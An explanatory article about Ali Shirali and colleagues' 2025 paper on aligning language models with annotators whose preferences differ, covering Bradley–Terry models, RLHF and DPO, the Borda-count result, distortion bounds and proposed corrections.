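# Ali Shirali on aligning AI models with people whose preferences differ

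## Who Ali Shirali is and how models are trained on human preferences

Ali Shirali is a machine learning researcher who studies algorithms that learn from people or make decisions about them. He is joint first author of a 2025 paper about a fundamental problem in how developers train language models. Developers use the judgments of human annotators to shape a model's answers. Annotators want different things, but the standard methods assume that everyone has the same preferences.

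Shirali earned two degrees in electrical engineering at Sharif University in Tehran. His master's dissertation was on predicting which subscribers leave a service in response to its recommendations. In 2021 he began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt. Hardt, now a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, lists him as a former student with a 2025 doctorate and a job at Voleon, a firm that applies machine learning to investment management.

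On his own page, Shirali groups his research under three questions. "What to optimize?" covers how to set an algorithm's goal when people's preferences conflict or one person's are inconsistent, and it includes the alignment paper. The question of how to decide covers his work on allocating scarce help under uncertainty. The last question, how to tell whether a system works, covers his studies of benchmarks and recommender systems. A collaboration with the property site Zillow, on how its published price estimates affect the housing market, resembles the work in that last group.

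The alignment paper, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), came out of a visit to Harvard in autumn 2024, where Shirali worked with Abebe and with Ariel Procaccia, who has brought ideas from voting theory into AI alignment. It is the joint work of six people. Shirali and Arash Nasr-Esfahany of MIT contributed equally, and Abebe and Procaccia share equal credit for advising. The other two are Abdullah Alomar (MIT and the company Ikigai Labs) and Parsa Mirtaheri (University of California, San Diego). The preprint dates from February 2025, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper that September. To follow its argument, readers need to know how preference training works when annotators agree.

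### From a choice to a reward

Preference training starts with a model that can already write passable answers. For example, a prompt might ask for help with an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The model writes two responses, one a blunt two lines and the other a courteous page, and an annotator picks the better one. Many such choices make up the training data.

A choice is not a score, and training needs something to maximize. The usual bridge is a hidden number, the reward r(y), that says how good response y is. (Everything here is for a fixed prompt x, which the formulas leave out.) The Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, links the number to the choice:

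Pr(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. If the rewards differ by 1, the annotator has a 73% chance of picking the response with the higher reward, and if they differ by 3, the chance is 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of anyone's rewards.

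The formula also allows for disagreement. With a gap of 1, annotators pick the worse response 27% of the time. Under the formula, two annotators who disagree about the email had the same probability of picking each response, and they differ only by chance. This is partly why using a single reward function for everyone can look harmless.

Once there is a reward, the task is to find a good policy. A policy π is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, π(y). The reference policy π_ref is the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt, the trained policy should maximize

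(expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ; π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward responses and lose the rest of the original model's behavior.

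Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, does this in two stages. The developers first fit a reward model to the annotators' choices. This model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. In the second stage, the policy generates responses, and the developers score them with the reward model and adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to raise the objective above. This stage is hard to tune, which is largely why there is interest in methods that skip it.

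### How DPO skips the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the most widely used direct alignment method. These methods fit the policy by minimizing a loss on the preference data, without a separate reward model. DPO's derivation is short, and the later results depend on exactly where it fails.

It begins with the fact that the objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy π* is

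π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ; π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when π equals π*. So the optimal policy is the old one with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Suppose there are just two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 73%, and at β = 0.5, where moving is cheaper, 88%.

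This solution is of little direct use for a language model, because nobody can sum over every possible text to compute Z. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z, and since Z is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β log( π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) ) − β log( π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) )

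In the example at β = 1, the probability of the better response rose from 50% to 73%, and that of the other fell from 50% to 27%. The logarithms of the new-to-old probability ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, the original reward gap. For any policy, well trained or not, β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) is the policy's induced reward, meaning the reward function for which that policy would be optimal.

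Reward gaps are all that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. Putting the induced reward into it turns any candidate policy into a prediction about annotators:

Pr(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ( β log( π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) ) − β log( π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) )

The developers' last step is to fit the policy by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, which here means choosing the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice, they minimize the sum of −log Pr(winner preferred to loser) over the dataset. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the induced reward is zero everywhere and every prediction is 50%. Training then shifts probability toward the winners and away from the losers until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible.

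If annotators choose according to a single Bradley–Terry reward, DPO is consistent under mild conditions, meaning that the fitted policy approaches π* as the amount of data grows without limit. RLHF fits its reward model using the same likelihood, but with an explicit reward instead of the one induced by the policy. Shirali and colleagues can therefore analyze DPO and apply the main lessons to RLHF.

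### When annotators want different things

The homogeneity assumption is that a single reward function, r, describes everybody's preferences. R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), which derives choice probabilities of this form from axioms, is about a single person, so it does not support this assumption. Machine learning researchers applied the model to groups largely because developers often cannot tell which annotator made which choice.

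To drop the assumption, Shirali and colleagues divide the population into user types. A type is a group of people who share one reward function, r(y; u) for type u, and within a type the Bradley–Terry formula holds as before. (A separate reward for every individual would be more faithful, but finite data could not support it.) If type u makes up a share p(u) of the population, a randomly chosen annotator's choice has the probability

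Pr(y₂ preferred to y₁) = Σ p(u) · σ( r(y₂; u) − r(y₁; u) ), summed over the types u

Suppose that, in the landlord example, half the annotators prefer the courteous page by a reward gap of 3 and the other half prefer the blunt lines by a gap of 1. The courteous page wins 95% of comparisons in the first group and 27% in the second, or about 61% overall. A dataset without annotator identities shows only the overall figure.

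A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is in general not a Bradley–Terry model. The mismatch can't be seen with only two responses, because some reward gap can reproduce any frequency strictly between 0 and 100%, but it can be seen with three. Suppose half the annotators almost always rank y₃ above y₂ above y₁, while the other half have no preference and choose at random. Then y₂ beats y₁, y₃ beats y₂, and y₃ beats y₁, each in 75% of comparisons. Under a single reward function, a frequency of 75% means a reward gap of about 1.1. The two gaps between neighbouring responses must then add up to 2.2, so y₃ would have to beat y₁ 90% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, maximum likelihood gives about 68% for each neighbouring pair and 82% for y₃ against y₁. More data of the same kind will not correct these errors.

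Shirali and colleagues prove this by comparing cycles of preferences. Under any single Bradley–Terry model, the chance that y₁ beats y₂, times the chance that y₂ beats y₃, times the chance that y₃ beats y₁, equals the product with all three comparisons reversed. They mix two types in equal parts, one with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the three responses and the other with 1, 2 and 4. The two products are then about 0.048 and 0.049. The gap is small because the types are similar, but a single reward function would make it exactly zero.

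Training a separate policy for each type doesn't help when the developer cannot tell a user's type at the time of answering. On some matters, such as truth or safety, a common standard may also matter more than personal fit. Shirali and colleagues therefore use a single policy for everyone. Their target is the average reward, which is the mean of the types' rewards weighted by each type's share of the population.

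Choosing a single policy for people who disagree is a collective decision. Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's rankings into one. Under one such rule, the Borda count, each voter ranking three options gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6, although three of the five voters prefer A to B. If C is removed, A beats B by three points to two, even though no voter has changed how they rank A and B. The Borda count thus violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the collective order of two options depend only on how people rank those two. The points a voter gives an option equal the number of options they rank below it, so the count carries over easily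 to pairwise data. There, a response's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn from the dataset. When annotators differ, DPO ends up ranking responses by this number rather than by average reward.

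## What RLHF and DPO optimize when annotators disagree

Shirali and colleagues argue for ranking responses by average reward instead of Borda count. A developer cannot infer the absolute level of any type's rewards from choices, so the way the developer combines the types' rewards should not depend on those levels. Otherwise, two developers with the same perfect data could end up training toward different policies.

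### The case for averaging, and its limits

In the landlord example, suppose that half of the annotators give the courteous page a reward of 3 and the blunt lines 0, while the other half give the page 1 and the blunt lines 2. A max-min rule picks the response whose lowest reward from either type is higher. This is the courteous page, whose lowest reward is 1, compared with 0 for the blunt lines. Adding 10 to both of the first group's rewards leaves every choice probability the same, but it raises the blunt lines' lowest reward to 2 while the page's stays at 1, so the rule now picks the blunt lines. Nash welfare, which multiplies the types' rewards together, also switches from the page to the blunt lines. The page scores 3 and the blunt lines 0 before the change, and they score 13 and 20 after it. The page's average reward is 1 higher than the blunt lines' both before and after the change.

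Proposition 3.1 in the paper generalizes this. Write r for the list of all types' rewards for one response, and f(r) for the combined reward. The optimal policy depends only on gaps in the combined reward, so f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) must be the same for every list c of added constants, one for each type. Setting c to −r₁ shows that the gap between two responses depends only on the difference r₂ − r₁. So f(r) − f(0) is additive, meaning that its value for the sum of two lists is the sum of its values for each. If f is also continuous, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. (Shirali and colleagues phrase the condition in terms of rankings, which would also allow the exponential of the average. That gives the same ranking but a different optimal policy.) Any weights satisfy the requirement on gaps. Shirali and colleagues think counting people unequally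 needs a strong justification. Counting them equally gives the average reward.

The best-known proposal that this excludes is max-min alignment. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which puts the worst-off first. The method fits a separate reward function for each group, then trains one policy to maximize the reward of the group that does worst. In one of the paper's experiments, most of the simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive, and a minority wanted them short. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews and ignored length.

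Proposition 3.1 shows that max-min needs a common zero point for different groups, which comparisons can't supply, but it does not show that protecting the worst-off is a mistake. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, choose a single policy by min-max regret. A type's regret is how far the policy falls short of the best that type could have had, so adding a constant to the type's rewards doesn't change it. The proposition doesn't rule this method out, because it covers only rules that combine the rewards of one response at a time, and regret also depends on the best alternative. The drawback is that a new option can change the collective order of the old ones, as with the Borda count.

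Averaging is also a problem because reward sizes may not be comparable across annotators. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a given reward gap makes everybody's choices equally noisy. It therefore assigns a larger gap to an annotator who picks the courteous page almost every time than to one who picks it less reliably, although the second may care just as much and be reading in a hurry. If each type's scale were unknown as well as its zero point, averaging would fail the proposition's test, since stretching one type's rewards can reverse the order of the averages. Even with a common scale, the average gives more weight to people who feel strongly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

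*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), also co-written by Procaccia, avoids a single aggregate by training a small set of reward functions, each with a weight and its own policy. If 61% of annotators choose the courteous page, then reward functions with about 61% of the total weight should score it higher, and likewise for every other pair. The method needs no annotator identities, and a number of reward functions on the order of 1/ε is enough to keep the mean squared error below ε. A chatbot could then show several answers side by side, use the policy that best fits a user's stated preference, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. The random draw is still a collective rule, similar to letting one randomly chosen person decide. The model also treats each annotator's preference as fixed, so if people choose noisily,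 the reward functions will reproduce their noise as though it were disagreement.

Shirali and colleagues do not claim to have settled how to aggregate preferences, which they call a social and policy question and not purely a technical one. A policymaker, for example, might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. In some settings there may be no reward function behind people's choices, and developers would have to state the goal in terms of choice probabilities. They also see a trained policy as a tool for making decisions and advise against using it to find out or represent what a population collectively wants.

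### From choices to Borda counts

Suppose the goal is to maximize average reward minus the usual penalty. The optimal policy then has an induced reward whose gaps equal the average gaps across types. DPO misses this policy because it fits the sigmoid of the induced gaps to the observed choice frequencies, and each frequency is an average of sigmoids, which differs from the sigmoid of the average. In the landlord example, the average gap is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which implies that the courteous page wins 73% of comparisons. It wins only 61%, so DPO infers a gap of 0.45. Strong preferences get too little weight for their size because the sigmoid flattens as gaps grow. A gap of 3 moves the choice probability 45 points from 50%, less than twice as far as a gap of 1 does.

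What DPO does rank by follows from its loss. Write s(y) for the policy's induced reward and P(y, y′) for the share of annotators' choices that favor y over y′. Suppose that developers draw both responses of each pair independently from the same distribution, D, and that the policy can give each response any probability. With unlimited data, the loss is the average over pairs of

−P(y, y′) · log σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) − (1 − P(y, y′)) · log( 1 − σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) )

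The derivative of this expression with respect to s(y) is σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) − P(y, y′). At the minimum, these derivatives must average to zero for every response y, which gives

average over y′ from D of σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) = average over y′ from D of P(y, y′)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher induced reward (Proposition 4.2 in the paper). The proposition gives only the order of the rewards, since the equation has no known closed-form solution for them. This order applies to how much training raises or lowers a response's probability relative to the reference policy, so a response that the reference policy strongly favored may still be the most likely one after training.

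Siththaranjan and colleagues first proved this result for the reward model in RLHF, where s(y) is the fitted reward and the equation is the same. They assumed that every pair was equally common, and Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO and to any sampling distribution. Developers did not choose the Borda count for its merits as a voting rule. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training objective can amount to a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to aggregate preferences.

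Siththaranjan and colleagues' result covers any hidden context, their term for something that affects choices but that the reward model can't observe, such as an annotator's identity. They also show that the Borda count and the average put responses in the same order if, roughly, people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response, independently of each other. This condition fails when people disagree more strongly about some responses than others.

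They built such a case in a synthetic experiment where the alternatives are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility (their word for reward) equals the number. From 0.8 upward, it is either double the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Average utility rises steadily over the whole range, but the Borda count drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. Standard preference learning recovered utilities that closely followed the Borda count.

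For a test on real data, they used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. They then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices gave the harmful answer the higher score in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness choices and 25% for one trained on both. Pooling conflicting judgments therefore has practical consequences, though an average of the two standards might also have produced a rate between 4% and 52%.

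### How the Borda count and the average come apart

Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally common types and two responses. Type A gives y₁ a reward of 6 and y₂ a reward of 1. Type B gives them 3 and 9. y₂ has the higher average reward, 5 to 4.5, and also narrowly wins the Borda count, with 50.2% of comparisons. The developers then add a third response, y₃, which has a reward of 2 for both types and is neither type's favorite.

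| Response | Reward, type A | Reward, type B | Average reward | Borda count without y₃ | Borda count with y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| y₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 0.34 |

Both types prefer y₁ to y₃, so y₁ wins 86% of its comparisons with y₃. Type A slightly prefers y₃ to y₂, so y₂ wins only 63% of its comparisons with y₃. The extra wins rank y₁ first, although nobody's preference between y₁ and y₂ has changed. (The counts in the table assume that the developers sample all responses equally often, and they include a response's ties with itself.) The ranking also depends on how often y₃ appears. If y₃ is worth 4 to both types, raising its share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% switches DPO's preference from y₂ to y₁. More data would not help, because the ranking depends on which comparisons the developers collect. However,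 y₁ and y₂ were nearly tied to begin with, which makes their order unusually easy to reverse.

Average reward and Borda count can rank responses differently even when there are only two. Suppose all annotators give y₁ a reward of 0.5. For y₂, 90% give a reward of 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10. Then y₁ has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but y₂ wins 56% of comparisons and has the higher Borda count, 0.53 against 0.47. The minority makes only a tenth of the choices, and at −10 it already rejects y₂ practically every time. Lowering its reward for y₂ to −1,000 would reduce the average by another 99 but leave the Borda count practically unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more everyday example, a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training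 on all users' pooled choices would lead the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the few who need them stand to gain far more than the others lose.

A third example, about summary length, is weaker than it looks as evidence that DPO promotes mediocrity. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward and the highest Borda count, but the Borda gap is only about 0.003. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all lengths equal probability, DPO would make medium summaries about 1% more likely than the others, while the optimal policy would make short and long ones 40% more likely than medium ones. The main problem here is that DPO leaves the three lengths almost equally likely.

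### A test on survey answers

To see how often such reversals might occur outside made-up examples, Shirali and colleagues analyzed 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They treated respondents' party leaning as their user type. Respondents did not compare answers in pairs, so the researchers inferred each group's rewards from the share of its members who gave each answer, assuming that this share is proportional to the exponential of the answer's reward. From these rewards they calculated how often each answer would be preferred to each of the others. They then searched for the smallest departure from equal sampling of the answers that would change the Borda ranking.

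Such a departure exists for 306 questions, or 20%, and for 136 it changes the top answer. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others (a total variation distance below 0.23) is enough. These cases result from differences between the groups, because no change in sampling could alter the ranking if all groups had the same rewards.

In response to one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda count puts "not too likely" first, although each group ranks it only second or third. The average reward puts "not at all likely" first. Shifting 20% of the sampling probability changes the Borda winner.

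These figures show what could happen under an unfavorable choice of sampling, and for four in five questions no choice would have mattered. According to the paper's appendix, the Borda count and the average reward agree on most questions, possibly because the groups often answer alike. Another problem is that respondents were describing their own plans and opinions, but the model treats differences among people of the same party as random noise in the choices of identical people. The study is better evidence that Borda rankings can be fragile than of how often language models go wrong. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) estimates the latter using simulated personas, and finds that standard RLHF disagreed with the population's true preferences 12% of the time.

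### How much average utility is at stake

The Borda result gives the order in which training ranks responses, but not how much utility is lost when that order is wrong. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, a concept from social choice theory. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations. They scale everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(b × the utility gap). The number b, which they call the temperature, determines how decisive choices are. In the terms used so far, rewards run from 0 to b.

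They prove that some loss is unavoidable. Imagine a small minority that gives one response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the majority gives that response 0 and all the others some tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly half of its comparisons, and the data look like coin tosses. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can find the minority's response, although its average utility is higher by a factor of

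(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

The factor is about 1.08 when b is 1 and about 2.5 when b is 5, and it approaches b/2 as b grows. It measures how far the sigmoid departs from a straight line. The noisier the annotators' choices are, the straighter the relevant part of the sigmoid is, and the closer the Borda count comes to the average.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. Without fitting a reward function, it looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other allowed policy. The allowed policies include the one with the highest average utility, so Nash learning can't do much worse than that policy. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do less well. For large b, the bounds are roughly as follows.

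| Method | Distortion with no limit on straying from the reference policy | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between b and b²/4 | at least exponential in b |
| Nash learning | b/2 | b/2 |

The first column is partly reassuring. With no limit on how far the model can stray from the reference model, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. The Borda rule has infinite distortion in classical voting theory because votes don't show how strongly voters feel. Noisy choices contain some of that information, which keeps the distortion finite.

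The exponential loss arises when the training data and the reference policy don't match. In the proof, most comparisons are against a response that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between the two responses the policy can realistically choose from, and it ranks those two in the wrong order. It is an open question whether losses this large can occur when developers sample the pairs from the reference policy itself. If they sample pairs in a correlated way, so that some responses are mostly compared with particular others, the loss has no upper limit for a given b. Gölz and colleagues think this could be a problem for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and samples new and highly ranked models more often.

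Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is set on the reward scale, which comparisons can't determine. In the example with the offended minority, adding 10 to everyone's rewards gives the two responses averages of 10.5 and 9.9, so choosing the wrong one reduces the average reward by a factor of 1.06. Setting each type's least favorite response to zero instead gives averages of 1.05 and 0.45, a factor of 2.3, even though annotators make exactly the same choices. The bounds cover the worst case, so they hold for both versions, but comparisons alone can't determine the loss for any particular population.

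## What more information about annotators makes possible

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the average-reward ranking from anonymous data, where nothing identifies who made each comparison or which comparisons came from the same person. They then work out how much better direct alignment can do as developers learn more about their annotators. The information they consider ranges from knowing that two choices came from the same person to having a label from every user type for every pair of responses.

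### Anonymous data

In the example with the offended minority, 90% of annotators prefer y₂ to y₁ by a reward gap of 0.5, and the other 10% prefer y₁ by 10.5. Response y₂ wins 56% of comparisons, although its average reward is 0.6 lower. In a second population, where everybody prefers y₂ by about 0.24, y₂ also wins 56% of comparisons, but its average reward is higher. Anonymous choices from the two populations have the same statistics, so an algorithm that ranks the responses correctly for one population will rank them incorrectly for the other, however large the dataset.

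Proposition 5.1 in the paper covers any set of two or more responses, any population with at least two types of annotators, and any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with reward gaps. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for two types of annotators who always pick the response they prefer.

The first of the paper's three proofs starts from the assumption that an algorithm can beat random guessing by some fixed margin, using a number of comparisons that depends only on the average rewards. In any population, every average reward stays the same if indifferent users are added until the original members make up only 1/γ of the total, and the original members' rewards are multiplied by γ. If γ is 100 in the example above, 99% of annotators choose at random and y₂ wins 50.4% of comparisons, but its average reward is still 0.6 lower. As γ grows, the data approach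 coin tosses, whatever the true ranking is. The algorithm would then have to produce every possible ranking with a better-than-chance probability from the same coin tosses, which is impossible because those probabilities add up to one.

Another proof uses Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result in social choice theory. An algorithm that learned the ranking from comparisons could rank each pair of responses regardless of the other responses, so it would satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. It would also have to avoid cycles even on nearly random data. A robust version of Arrow's theorem shows that only rules close to a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything, can meet both conditions.

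The proposition makes no assumption about how strongly people can feel or how their rewards for different responses are related. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume a good deal about both and find that one comparison per person is enough. They represent each response as a vector of d numbers and each voter as a vector θ, also of d numbers, with length 1. A voter's utility for a response is the inner product of the two vectors. The voter picks the first of two responses if the inner product of θ and q is positive, where q is the first response's vector minus the second's.

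Suppose the developers choose the direction of q at random. They add up the q's from all comparisons in which the voter picked the first response and divide by the total number of comparisons. On average, each voter contributes a fixed multiple of their θ, so the result points in the direction of the average θ. Since utilities are linear, a voter with the average θ would have the population's average utility for each response. The number of voters needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to d.

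This result depends largely on fixing the length of θ. That gives everybody preferences of the same overall strength, which rules out the indifferent users and scaled-up rewards in the proof of Proposition 5.1. Ge and colleagues also assume that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any direction they choose, which an ordinary preference dataset doesn't guarantee.

### Two comparisons from the same person

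Shirali and colleagues keep their general model and ask what developers gain from knowing that the same person made two of the choices. The developers still don't know who that person is or which type they belong to.

DPO treats the overall choice frequency as if it were the sigmoid of the average gap. A Taylor expansion around the average gap shows what this leaves out. Write Δ(u) for type u's reward gap between y₂ and y₁, Δ̄ for its average over types, and V for its variance over types. Then

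average over u of σ( Δ(u) ) ≈ σ( Δ̄ ) + ½ · σ″( Δ̄ ) · V

There is no term in the first derivative because the types' deviations from the average cancel. The second derivative, σ″, is negative for positive gaps and positive for negative ones, so disagreement pulls the predicted frequency toward 50%. First-order corrected DPO, as Shirali and colleagues call their method, replaces Δ̄ with the policy's induced reward gap, h, and predicts that y₂ wins with probability

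σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the recommended value, based on the expansion, is 1. The developers then fit the policy by maximum likelihood as before. Because the corrected value can fall below zero, they replace negative or very small values with a small positive number before taking logarithms.

The variance V can't be estimated from anonymous data. Proposition 5.2 shows this for M-estimators, the broad class of methods that minimize a sum of losses over data points. With unlimited anonymous data, the overall choice frequencies are the only feature of the population that affects this sum. The two populations with a 56% vote have the same frequencies, but V is 10.9 in the first and zero in the second.

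Linked comparisons help because they show whether people who make one choice also tend to make another. The developers train a joint likelihood model, J, to predict the probability that the same person picks the second response in both of two comparisons. They then put the same pair of responses into both places. J₁ is the model's probability that a person picks y₂ both times, and J₂ is the probability that they pick y₂ the first time and y₁ the second. Lemma 5.3 gives the estimate

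V ≈ ( J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² ) / σ′( Δ̄ )²

J₁ + J₂ is the overall frequency with which y₂ wins, and the numerator is the variance of that frequency across types. Dividing by the squared slope of the sigmoid approximately converts this variance into the variance of reward gaps. The policy's gap, h, again replaces the unknown Δ̄.

The model J is trained on pairs of comparisons that are usually different, but the formula uses its predictions for pairs in which both comparisons are the same. J must therefore generalize to a case that may never occur in the data. Asking annotators the same question twice wouldn't be a good substitute, because they would probably remember and repeat their first answer, and the formula assumes that a person's two choices are independent given their type.

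The correction works well in the landlord example, where the reward gaps are 3 and −1 for the two halves of the annotators. With a perfect J, the paper's formulas give J₁ = 0.49, J₂ = 0.12 and V = 3.0, though the true variance is 4. At the correct average gap of 1, the correction lowers the predicted share of wins for the courteous page from 73% to 59%, close to the actual 61%.

In the harder case of the offended minority, the formula gives a V of 0.67 instead of 10.9, because the sigmoid is almost flat at a gap of −10.5. If training starts from a gap of zero, the corrected method converges to a gap of about 0.28 in favor of y₂, compared with 0.24 for DPO and a correct value of −0.6. The correction can therefore help when disagreement is moderate but fail when a few people have very strong preferences, which is where averaging differs most from counting votes.

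### Asking richer questions

How much can be learned from two comparisons per voter depends heavily on the assumptions. In the linear model of Ge and colleagues, two are enough to identify the whole distribution of voter types, while one identifies the average voter but not the spread around that average. If half the voters have types close to θ and the other half have types close to −θ, every comparison splits the population evenly, whatever θ is, and every response has an average utility of about zero. Some responses divide the two halves sharply and others leave everybody indifferent, but one comparison per voter isn't enough to tell these responses apart.

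With a second comparison from each voter, developers can identify the distribution's second moment, the average of the products of a voter's coordinates. They can use this and the average voter to calculate how much voters' utilities for any response vary. They could then choose a response by its average utility minus a penalty for inequality. In the model of Shirali and colleagues, by contrast, developers need the variance even to estimate the average correctly.

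The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes similar results in two linear models. In one, annotators choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and in the other they always pick the response they prefer. In both models, one comparison per annotator isn't enough to support more egalitarian goals, but two are enough to identify the distribution of types under mild conditions.

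Identifying the whole distribution in principle is much easier than estimating it. Ge and colleagues' bound on the number of voters needed to estimate the third moment grows roughly as d² with three comparisons per voter, but as d¹¹ with only two. Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so d is large and the d¹¹ bound is useless in practice. For the second moment, two comparisons from each of a number of voters roughly proportional to d are enough.

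Another option is to ask how strong a preference is. Ge and colleagues show that asking each voter one graded question, which records whether the utility gap exceeds a threshold, also identifies the distribution for almost every threshold. Many preference datasets already contain such ratings. The result depends on the threshold meaning the same thing to everyone, and the researchers leave open how many voters the method would need.

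Chidambaram and colleagues recommend having each annotator rank at least three responses. They prove that binary comparisons can't identify hidden preferences even with infinitely many annotators, if each annotator supplies a finite amount of data. Rankings of three or more responses can identify them, even when the rankings are incomplete. In an extreme case, if half the annotators always rank A over B over C and the other half always rank C over B over A, each pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everybody chose at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because random annotators would produce all six possible rankings equally often, while these annotators produce only two.

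They combine this idea with a version of DPO based on expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden groups. The method infers annotators' types from their choices and trains a mixture of language models to match. Shirali and colleagues object that it adds a lot of complexity, lacks guarantees, and needs further assumptions to identify the types. The proof about rankings partly resolves the last objection, but only for developers who collect rankings.

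In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) also start from the finding that binary choices by anonymous annotators can't identify the population's average preference. They try to supply the missing information by using how long annotators take to choose. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times could help distinguish an offended minority from a mildly dissatisfied one. Developers could record these times without asking more questions, though a fast choice may also come from a careless annotator.

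### A label from every type

Suppose that developers do know the types. There are k of them, all equally common, and one annotator of each type labels every pair of responses. A direct alignment method can then be consistent, as Proposition 6.1 shows, with the following loss for each pair:

- −log σ( k · h ) if every type chose y₂
- −log σ( −k · h ) if every type chose y₁
- 0 if the types disagreed

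With one type, this is DPO's loss. It works because σ(z)/σ(−z) = exp(z). The probability that all types choose y₂ is the product of σ(Δ(u)) over the types, and the probability that they all choose y₁ is the product of σ(−Δ(u)). The ratio of the first to the second is the exponential of the sum of the types' gaps. When all types agree, they therefore choose y₂ with probability σ(k · Δ̄). The policy's prediction is σ(k · h), which is correct when h equals the average gap, Δ̄.

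In the two-type example where type A prefers y₁ by 5 and type B prefers y₂ by 6, the average gap is 0.5 in favor of y₂. The paper's formulas imply that both types choose y₂ in 0.67% of comparisons and both choose y₁ in 0.25%. y₂ is therefore chosen in 73% of the unanimous cases, which is σ(1), and the fitted gap is 0.5, matching the true average. But the types disagree in over 99% of comparisons, and those can't be used, so the developers need about 220 labels to get one usable comparison.

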